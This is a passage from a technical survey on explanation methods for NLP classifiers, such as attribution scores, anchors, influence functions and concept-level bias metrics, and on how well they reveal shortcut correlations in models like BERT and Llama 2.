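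Methods that avoid this problem can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the path. *Shapley values*, another common method, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. They give each input half the credit because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

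Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the path and how a method removes a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer who reports that "ramen" has a score of zero should therefore also report the method and its settings.

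### Scores for phrases and rules over words

Scoring words separately can misrepresent words that work together. For example, a sentiment model might score "not bad" at 2, "bad" alone at −3, "not" alone at −1 and an empty text at 0. If LIME treats all four versions as equally close to the original, the best-fitting weights are 1 for "not" and −1 for "bad". Those weights add up to 0 for the whole phrase, while the model's score is 2. They also make "not" look positive by itself, although the model scores it at −1.

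A phrase-level explanation can give "not bad" its own score of 2. The two words alone add up to −4, so combining them adds 6 points. To measure such effects, we need to know how much each part matters outside this sentence. Masking "interesting" in "not interesting", for example, makes the sentence less negative, so "interesting" looks like a negative word.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, address this by varying the surrounding words. They define the importance of a phrase $p$ as

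$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[f(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x} \setminus p)\big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a version of the text with new words around the phrase, and $\hat{x} \setminus p$ is the same version with the phrase masked. A small language model supplies the new words. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method samples different neighbors for "very", masks "very" each time and averages the change in the model's output. Subtracting the scores of two parts from the score of their combination then gives the extra effect of combining them.

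The words that interact may also be far apart. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for individual words can highlight the name, but they can't show that the model matched its two occurrences. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans.

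Interactions between tokens are hard to score because there are so many possible combinations. A text with 20 tokens has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 parts of an input. SPEX can handle about 1,000, on the assumption that only a few of the possible interactions matter. On long inputs, its explanations reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than explanations that scored each part separately.

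Another kind of phrase-level explanation is an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a small set of words that is nearly enough to fix the prediction, whatever the rest of the text contains. For "This movie is not bad", the *anchor* is the rule "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". The precision of a rule $A$ is

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\big]$$

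To estimate a rule's precision, a program keeps the words in the rule and replaces some of the others with similar words of the same part of speech. The estimate is the share of these variants that get the same prediction as the original. If the original is classified as positive, and so are 97 of 100 variants that keep "not" and "bad", the estimate is 97%. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%.

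The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each word of the text. It keeps the word that gives the highest estimated precision and repeats this until the rule is precise enough. Short rules are preferable because they usually have more *coverage*, so they apply to more texts. Unlike a LIME score, a rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so readers don't have to guess whether "not" would also be positive in another sentence. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behavior on new examples more accurately and with less effort than people with LIME-style explanations.

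An anchor can also expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answered questions about a photo of a dog. For the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The 95% guarantee covers only the kinds of variants that the program generates, many of which are just as unnatural as that last question.

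### From single explanations to a list of suspects

Because an explanation covers only one prediction and a shortcut affects many, *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) pools scores over whole datasets to list likely shortcut words.

Their scores came from BERT's *attention*, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token when it builds its summary of the text. They gave each score a positive or negative sign to match the predicted label, multiplied it by the model's confidence and averaged the results for each word. Rare words sometimes ranked high by chance, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

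$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

where $I_t$ is the word's share of the pooled scores, $c_t$ is the number of times it occurs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

To separate shortcuts from genuine signs of sentiment, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on a second dataset and looked for words that were much more important in the first. "Great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

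This comparison also flags words like "delicious", which express an opinion but rarely appear outside food reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore added a last step, in which they replaced each flagged word with synonyms. They assumed that replacing a genuine sentiment word would hardly change the model's accuracy, but that replacing a shortcut would change it. For example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container changed the prediction from negative to positive.

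Three people then judged whether each word on the list determined the sentiment of sentences that contained it. If it didn't, it counted as a true shortcut. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
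| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The lists included "burgers" and "patio" for Yelp, and brands such as Pyrex and Cuisinart for kitchen products. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference. The final figures were 34% for film reviews and 60% for Yelp.

The percentages show that the method finds words that don't express sentiment. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on those words, because the judges never saw how the model used them. The synonym test does involve the model's predictions, but "keep loaf I made fresh" is awkward English, and the awkwardness alone might change a prediction. The test would also miss reliance on the concept of food, since "loaf" is food too.

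Wang and colleagues could check their method better on a dataset of biographies, where a model had to tell surgeons from other physicians. Other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the dataset to encourage models to use gendered words. The method's top 50 words included 9 of the 12 gendered words on a list made in advance.

The researchers also masked the confirmed shortcut words in the training data and retrained the sentiment models. Accuracy on reviews from a different source rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, and in one of six comparisons it fell slightly. Either the models relied little on these words, or masking them left other shortcuts in place.

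### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

Nobody knows in advance which words a real model relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has found them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this problem by planting shortcuts themselves. A test was necessary because explanation methods can disagree. When several were applied to one BERT model and one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could not have told from these scores whether it did.

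Bastings and colleagues used short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts in which they inserted invented tokens at random places. The tokens determined the label of each copy in one of three ways:

- With a *single token*, one invented token meant label 0 and another meant label 1.
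- With a *token in context*, those two tokens determined the label only if a third invented token was also present.
- With an *ordered pair*, both tokens were present and the one that came first determined the label.

In the last two designs, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model learned that a token by itself did not indicate the label.

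They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in order, and checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. The models scored at least 99.7% on test texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so nothing else in them could have been used to predict the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the models had also learned the real task.

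The researchers knew which tokens made up the shortcut, so they could measure each method's precision. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, precision is the fraction of those tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test texts. The three numbers in each cell below are for film sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
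|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 99 / 99 / 99% | 99 / 87 / 99% | 100 / 96 / 100% |
| BERT, gradient times input | 29 / 59 / 41% | 58 / 35 / 43% | 31 / 50 / 47% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 71 / 99 / 69% | 58 / 62 / 50% | 71 / 61 / 47% |
| BERT, LIME | 98 / 99 / 100% | 88 / 77 / 59% | 77 / 71 / 78% |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 95 / 100 / 37% | 50 / 50 / 54% | 51 / 52 / 56% |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 100 / 100 / 100% | 76 / 35 / 68% | 92 / 81 / 88% |
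| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100 / 100 / 100% | 87 / 71 / 71% | 71 / 79 / 78% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 / 100 / 100% | 84 / 66 / 85% | 85 / 80 / 66% |

The gradient norm, the simplest method, worked best for BERT. It found nearly all the planted tokens, although it completely missed the shortcut in the toy model above. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because some of its connections carry information past a layer unchanged.

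Methods that found single-token shortcuts did not always find shortcuts involving two tokens. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 35% for token-in-context shortcuts in long film reviews. Real shortcuts often involve several tokens. For example, other researchers had found that sentiment models rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself.

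### Small settings with large effects

The figures for integrated gradients and LIME in the table come from some of their better settings. Bastings and colleagues varied the details of each method and found that some of these details mattered as much as the choice of method.

The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one for each number in its embedding, and a program has to reduce the list to one score. Using the list's length as a vector gave the excellent results for BERT. Using the average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel, reduced precision to between 34% and 46%. According to Bastings and colleagues, this explains why another team, which had followed earlier advice to use the average, found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in film sentences.

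For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered most. On full film reviews with a single planted token, precision for BERT was 99% with a baseline of mask tokens, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. Explaining the model's probability instead of its log-odds reduced precision with the mask-token baseline from 99% to 80%. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference.

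For ordered pairs in full film reviews, LIME's precision for BERT rose from 44% with 100 altered copies of each review to 70% with 1,000, but barely improved with 3,000. LIME also usually worked better when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words than when it used the mask token or deleted the words.

Precision doesn't show how far down the list the missed tokens are. For ordered pairs in Wikipedia comments, averaging the LSTM's gradients gave a precision of 60%, compared with 56% for the gradient norm. But with averaging, a developer would have had to read 21 tokens down the list on average to find both planted tokens, compared with 13 for the gradient norm.

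Each result comes from one training run, and the tests cover only two-label tasks in English, so they don't establish that the gradient norm is the best method for today's large models. However, a developer can repeat the procedure on their own model by planting a shortcut of the suspected kind, then use whichever method finds it most reliably.

### High scores when there is nothing to find

Bastings and colleagues tested whether methods find a shortcut that exists. Every method also produces a top-scoring token when there is no shortcut. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) examines which tokens score highest in that case.

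Researchers made sequences of 20 tokens and labeled them at random. One dataset contained only periods and commas, for example, and another mixed "table", "the" and periods. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version, on 8,000 sequences per dataset. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and did no better than chance on new sequences. Over many texts, an unbiased explanation should therefore rank each of the 20 positions as most important about 5% of the time.

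Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for four of their six methods on the sequences of periods and commas.

| Method | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favored the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions but favored periods over commas. On average across the three datasets, ModernBERT's explanations showed no more position bias than BERT's, but more bias toward particular tokens.

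Some of this bias may come from the models. Training on random labels can leave a model with an arbitrary preference for early tokens, and a good explanation should reveal it. But the methods differed from one another on the same trained models, so the models can't be the only source. The methods that differed most from the others were usually the most biased.

Two standard checks failed to detect the problem. One measures how much deleting the top-scoring token changes the prediction, and the other measures how much keeping only that token changes it. Both gave values near zero for every method because these models' outputs hardly depended on the text.

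Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on a task they could learn, which was detecting causal statements. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared with its sentences in all six possible orders. Both models scored above 98%. If position had no effect, the top-scoring token would fall in each of the three sentence positions equally often, but BERT's explanations somewhat favored the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. This bias was much smaller than on the random data, which suggests that explanations are more trustworthy when the text contains a strong cue.

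Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that features can get high scores just because they stand out. They used images rather than text, and trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each, or with no watermark.

The first group of networks relied on the watermark. They scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The networks trained on the balanced images scored about 0.89 on both sets.

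All five explanation methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in every group, giving its area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether the network had learned from informative or balanced watermarks explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, with no trained network, produced similar maps.

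A high score for the watermark may be correct, because a network may have to process the watermark to identify the animal behind it, and a network trained without watermarks may still respond to one. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the network used the watermark as one, and the scores could hardly distinguish networks that did from networks that didn't.

Text has no brightness or edges, so these results may not carry over to words, but they do point to a gap in the planting test. Bastings and colleagues' invented tokens were unusual as well as informative, so a method that always highlights unusual tokens would have scored well. Applying the method to the same texts with a model trained on the original data would help to rule this out. If the planted tokens also ranked first for that model, their high scores would not be evidence of a learned shortcut.

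## What word- and phrase-level explanations cannot show

Even if an explanation method scored every word correctly, some shortcuts would still be hard to see because they are not properties of individual words.

### Word overlap belongs to no single word

A model that follows the word-overlap rule answers "entailment" for the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager" because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This overlap is a property of the sentence pair, so no single word has it. "Secretary" matters to this model, but it also matters to a model that correctly represents who encouraged whom, so accurate importance scores for the two models could look alike. Because every pair in HANS has complete overlap, even a successful method would highlight the whole input, as Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021)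 point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*.

Scores for pairs of tokens come closer to revealing a shortcut than scores for single tokens do. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) describes two ways to compute them. One masks nearly all the other tokens, which can leave the model with nonsensical input. The other applies a procedure like integrated gradients to the attention links between tokens. Such scores might show that the model matched "secretary" in one sentence with "secretary" in the other, but a careful reader would match them too. The shortcut is to treat such matches as sufficient regardless of word order, and the links in one example don't show whether the model does that.

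Phrase-level explanations also have difficulty capturing word overlap. Many build up from words to phrases to sentences, and *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) notes that this limits them to interactions between neighboring spans. The matching words in an NLI pair are usually far apart. An anchor can include distant words, but it consists of particular words, so it can't express the general condition "every word of the hypothesis is in the premise".

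### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared word scores with a method that scores training examples instead. An *influence function* estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had adapted the technique from statistics to neural networks. The influence of training example $z_i$ is

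$$I_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z_i)$ is the loss on the training example, and $\mathcal{L}(\hat y)$ is the loss on the test text, treating the model's prediction as the right answer. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The last two factors estimate how the example shifted the weights, and the first converts that shift into an effect on the prediction. A positive score means removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

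The estimate is only guaranteed under conditions that BERT doesn't meet, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. When they removed the most supportive 10% of training examples, average confidence fell by 6.0% on sentiment and 11.6% on NLI. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on sentiment and hardly changed it on NLI.

They then tested whether the two kinds of explanation agree. They deleted one word from a test text, recomputed the influences and counted how many of the most influential 0.1% of training examples stayed the same. If the methods agree, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change that set the most.

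| Deleted word | Still on the list, sentiment | Still on the list, NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65% | 46% |
| Middle score | 84% | 79% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 76% | 33% |

In Han and colleagues' comparison, the methods agreed on sentiment but not on NLI, where deleting the word that counted most against the prediction had the larger effect. They conclude that word scores suit tasks where single words decide the answer and may not suit NLI. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and their word scores were computed as gradient times input, which did poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' planted-word tests.

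The training examples are more persuasive. For the manager and secretary example, the most supportive ones included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". Neither pair is about managers, but the sentences in each pair share most of their words.

Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence and word overlap, then fitted a curve. The curve bends upward if the most influential examples, for or against the prediction, have unusually high overlap. The average bend, in thousandths, was about 3.3 for HANS pairs and 0.65 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. When they added a negation to HANS hypotheses, the bend for overlap dropped from 3.05 to 0.53, and the bend for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27.

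However, the bend was almost identical for HANS pairs that the model labeled as entailment (3.28) and as non-entailment (3.30). Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model detected the overlap in both cases. The similarity also means that the measure can't distinguish pairs where overlap determined the label from those where it didn't. They accept that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence of reliance.

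Pezeshkpour and colleagues object that a user shown whole training examples has to read them and guess what they have in common, so they highlight the words that made each example relevant. They tested this on HANS pairs that a model had wrongly labeled as entailment. The top word occurred in both sentences of the training pair 72% to 81% of the time when they chose training examples by similarity to the test pair, but only 38% to 40% when they chose by influence, compared with 17% for random choice. To find this pattern, someone also had to think of measuring overlap.

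### One word can carry several concepts

In reviews of shoes, "small" is usually about size. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* lists it among the ten words most closely associated with that concept, along with "sizing" and "9m". In a restaurant review, "small" could describe a portion, a dining room or a bill. A high score for the word shows that the model used it, but not which concept the model used it for.

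Averaging a word's effect over many reviews can hide the difference between its uses. If "small" lowers a model's score by 2 points when it describes a portion and raises it by 1 when it describes a cozy room, and the two uses are equally common, the average effect is −0.5, which matches neither use.

Real reviews contain this kind of overlap. For *GERestaurant*, Hellwig, Bink and colleagues (2024) had people label every opinion in 3,078 sentences from German restaurant reviews with its topic and the term that names what was judged. "Essen" ("food") was the term in 302 opinions about food and 14 about price. "Lokal" (a restaurant or pub) was the term in 12 opinions about the general impression and 12 about the ambience.

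The word "delicious" both mentions food and praises it, so its score doesn't show which of the two a model is using. One model might add 3 points for any mention of food and another might add 3 points for praise, and both would give "delicious" a score of 3. The developer can tell the models apart only with texts that contain one feature without the other, such as a complaint about cold ramen.

### Concepts with no telltale word

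"We waited forty minutes and had to ask twice" is a complaint about service, but no word in it names the service or the staff. Hellwig and colleagues' annotators marked such opinions as implicit, and these opinions were much more common in criticism than in praise.

| Topic | Implicit among positive opinions | Implicit among negative opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 83 of 963 (9%) | 98 of 630 (16%) |
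| Service | 69 of 583 (12%) | 177 of 493 (36%) |
| Ambience | 26 of 338 (8%) | 42 of 141 (30%) |
| Price | 1 of 46 (2%) | 41 of 190 (22%) |

English reviews show something similar. *Generative Sentiment Analysis via Latent Category Distribution and Constrained Decoding* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of restaurant reviews in which 879 of 3,658 opinions (24%) have no stated subject.

An implicit opinion can still contain clues. In one of the German sentences, the writer complains that it was much too loud, like in a club, and a word-level explanation could highlight "loud". But a developer looking for words that name the ambience would not find any.

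Praise for service uses an explicit term more often than criticism does, which also distorts the correlation. Excluding neutral opinions, 62% of service opinions with an explicit term are positive, compared with 54% when implicit ones are included. A developer who searched for "waiter" and "service" would therefore think that mentioning service correlates with praise much more strongly than it does.

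### One concept, 200 terms

Even when every mention of a concept includes a word that identifies it, the concept's effect may be spread over too many words to show up in any one of them. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. Of these, 2,000 mention food, and 1,400 of those are positive. Each food review uses one of 200 food terms, such as "ramen" or "lamb", and each term appears in ten reviews.

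A typical term then appears in seven positive reviews and three negative ones. If the term had no connection with the label, the chance of seven or more positives out of ten would be

$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.17$$

so nobody would find this surprising. For the concept as a whole, the z-test that Gardner and colleagues applied to words gives

$$z = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/2{,}000}} \approx 17.9$$

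The concept is therefore about 18 standard errors from chance, while a typical term is 1.3. The share of positive reviews is 70% in both cases, but the concept appears in more reviews, and $z$ grows with the square root of the number of reviews.

Testing each term separately can't solve this. To keep the risk of any false alarm among 200 terms below about 5%, each term needs a probability below 0.00025. A term with ten positives out of ten has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so no food term could pass, however one-sided its reviews. Phrases are even harder to test than words because they are rarer, as "spicy ramen" is rarer than "ramen".

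Real vocabularies are less even than this. "Essen" alone accounts for 20% of the explicit food opinions in Hellwig and colleagues' data, and a word that common could easily stand out. But the five most frequent terms together cover only 29%, so a developer who found and removed them would leave most mentions of food in place.

The effect can also be split among words within a single review. Suppose a model adds 3 points if a review mentions any food at all, and the review says "The ramen and the dumplings were cold". Deleting either dish changes nothing because the other remains, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both words zero. Shapley values give them 1.5 each. If the review named six dishes, each would get 0.5, and a single word that adds 1 point would rank above all of them. Each score is correct by its own definition, but none gives the full 3-point effect. A phrase-level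 score for "the ramen and the dumplings" would be 3, but only because the two dishes are next to each other in the sentence.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

A developer who suspects that a model relies on mentions of food can check the scores of food words. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* examines what happens when the user doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut. The study used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs rather than text. The researchers trained some classifiers to rely on a planted signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) and others that relied on none of these.

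They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores each pixel, much as word-level explanations score each token. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined. The third kind ranks training examples by influence.

The attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when a classifier relied on it, but they also highlighted it for classifiers that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for classifiers that ignored the tag had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to a map that marks only the tag. The methods struggled to detect reliance on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms. It could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them, because the scores for other concepts did not reveal it.

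The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers for a classifier that relied on a planted signal.

| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

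Explanations made people more doubtful even without a warning, but the median fell below the middle of the scale only for people who were warned and saw concept activation.

These results may not carry over to text, because a reader can at least recognize each highlighted word. A small user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues gives some evidence. They planted adjectives, first names or pronouns as shortcuts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them from a model's mistakes. The students' accuracy was 4% with influential training examples, 32% with word scores and 47% with words highlighted inside the training examples. The students knew that the shortcuts were words, which should have made word scores especially useful.

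The blur is also a reason for caution about word-level explanations of text. Of the three planted signals, it is the most like politeness or formality, which can run through a whole text without being in any particular word.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which group a model belonged to, and tested it on models it hadn't seen. With integrated gradients, this second classifier scored 72% to 83% on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

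On the second set, it scored at least 98% even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in those explanations that a person could use. So an explanation may be informative even if a human reader finds nothing useful in it.

But the reply doesn't give a developer a way to find an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 models of each kind to train the detector, and they could make the unreliable ones only because they had chosen the signal themselves. The experiment doesn't show that a detector trained on stripes would recognize reliance on another signal.

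### Pooling scores over many texts

Wang and colleagues' method of pooling scores over a dataset partly addresses the 200-term problem. A single explanation might highlight "pancakes" for any number of reasons, but a list drawn from thousands of reviews can show a pattern. Their list for Yelp reviews included "tastes", "burgers", "donuts" and "pancakes", which readers would associate with food. The method found these words without anyone naming the concept in advance.

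Someone reading a list of words still has to work out what concept the words share, and rare words may never reach the list. Wang and colleagues penalize rare words, which makes a concept spread over many of them harder to find. With natural logarithms and the settings they tried, a word that occurs 10 times needs 3 to 17 times the pooled score of a word that occurs 2,000 times to rank equally.

Pooling also depends on having texts in which the shortcut appears. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirmed that a sentiment model relied on these. Reversing the ratings, so that 1 became 9, changed 34% of its predictions. Integrated gradients put a number among the five highest-scoring tokens in 78% of the 100 test reviews, but the researchers had picked only reviews that contained a rating. They describe building a useful test set as the biggest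 challenge for this approach.

### Adding up the scores of related words

If the developer already suspects food, they can write a list of food words, or *lexicon*, and add up the words' scores, which combines the effect spread over many wordings. The list doesn't have to be complete. With only 100 of the 200 terms, it would cover 1,000 of the reviews that mention food, and the correlation would still be 12.6 standard errors from chance.

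A lexicon can't include implicit mentions, and it treats a word the same way in every context. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) describes a sentiment dictionary that scores "miss" as negative, although in the society pages of the *New York Times* the word is usually a title for an unmarried woman. Removing misread words, which someone first had to identify, brought two other dictionaries' scores for the newspaper closer to the consensus.

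A high total also doesn't show that the model relies on the concept. A model that has learned only "burger" and "pizza" would also produce a high total, but it would ignore "ceviche". A shortcut can also depend on more than a handful of words. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* reports that masking the ten words most associated with each concept didn't fully remove the models' bias.

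Some newer methods use the word "concept" more loosely. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, criticize token-level scores for large language models, partly because these scores measure whether a model repeats its exact words. Their method, ConceptX, replaces words in a prompt and measures how much the meaning of the response changes, so responses can differ in wording and still count as similar. But each "concept" in the prompt is a single content word, such as a noun or verb, so the method doesn't group "ramen" with "lamb".

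### Comparing two models

Scoring the same texts with a second model that lacks the shortcut helps to rule out false alarms, as it does with planted tokens. For a natural shortcut, though, the developer needs a model known to be free of it, which usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing which tokens have similar internal representations in the model before and after fine-tuning. If "ramen" was close to other dishes before and is close to "wonderful" after, fine-tuning has probably made the model associate it with praise.

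This method doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts, but it requires access to the model's internals and can miss a shortcut that was there before fine-tuning. The result is again a list of words. For one dataset of toxic comments, the list included "Canada", "witches", "monkeys" and "animals". A reader might group the last two under one concept, but the list doesn't show whether the model groups them too.

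## Measuring whether a model relies on a concept

To measure reliance on a concept, researchers first have to find the texts that mention it. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* did this for five datasets and then tested three models, none of them current anymore. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and gave GPT-3.5 examples in its prompt.

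| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Shoe | Rate shoe reviews from 0 to 4 | 70,117 | size, color, style |
| IMDB | Sort film reviews into positive and negative | 14,956 | acting, comedy, music |
| Yelp | Sort business reviews into positive and negative | 34,184 | food, price, service |
| CeBaB | Rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | 7,350 | food, service, ambiance |
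| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 2,393 | country, history |

People had already labeled the concepts in CeBaB. For the other datasets, GPT-3.5 listed the concepts in each text. The researchers picked frequent concepts whose presence shouldn't affect the right answer, and GPT-3.5 then marked the texts that mention them.

### Comparing accuracy with and without the concept

A model that ignores food should do equally well on positive reviews whether or not they mention food, and the same goes for negative reviews. For each label $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's accuracy on texts that have the label and mention the concept, minus its accuracy on texts that have the label and don't. With two labels, the study's measure is

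$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

where 1 is positive and 0 is negative. A model that treats food as a sign of praise gains accuracy on positive reviews that mention it and loses accuracy on negative ones, so its score is above zero. If reviews about food are just harder, both differences fall together and the subtraction cancels this out. In the invented restaurant data, the food rule scores 200 points, the maximum, and the opinion classifier scores 0.

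DistilBERT scored 12.07 for "music" after training on the original IMDB reviews. We can work out roughly where this came from, because the study also reports accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. It was 88.93% for reviews that mention music and 91.55% for the rest. Each figure is an average over the two labels, so

$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_0 = 12.07, \qquad \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_0}{2} = 88.93 - 91.55 = -2.62$$

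which gives $\Delta_1 \approx 3.4$ and $\Delta_0 \approx -8.7$. The model was about 3 points more accurate on positive reviews if they mentioned music, and about 9 points less accurate on negative ones. Overall accuracy differed by less than 3 points because the gain on one label hid much of the loss on the other.

With five ratings, Bias@C averages $\Delta_i - \Delta_j$ over all pairs in which $i$ is the higher rating. This simplifies to

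$$\text{Bias@C} = 0.4\,(\Delta_4 - \Delta_0) + 0.2\,(\Delta_3 - \Delta_1)$$

The middle rating drops out, and the maximum is 120 instead of 200, so a score of 12 for shoe reviews is not quite the same as a score of 12 for film reviews.

Fairness research uses the same two differences to compare groups of people. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) calls them the true positive rate disparity and the true negative rate disparity. Bias@C is the first disparity minus the second.

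Bias@C compares different texts, so it tests reliance less directly than Ravuru and Srivastava's edited texts do. For example, negative reviews that mention music may often be mixed, and so harder to classify.

### Strengthening the link in the training data

For each concept, the researchers then made a skewed version of the training data by removing the texts that mentioned the concept and had its less common label. In CeBaB, for example, every remaining review about food was positive. If a model learns the link between concept and label, its score should move toward the label that remains.

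| Concept | Remaining label | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, skewed | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | Negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Shoes: color | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Shoes: style | Positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| IMDB: acting | Positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
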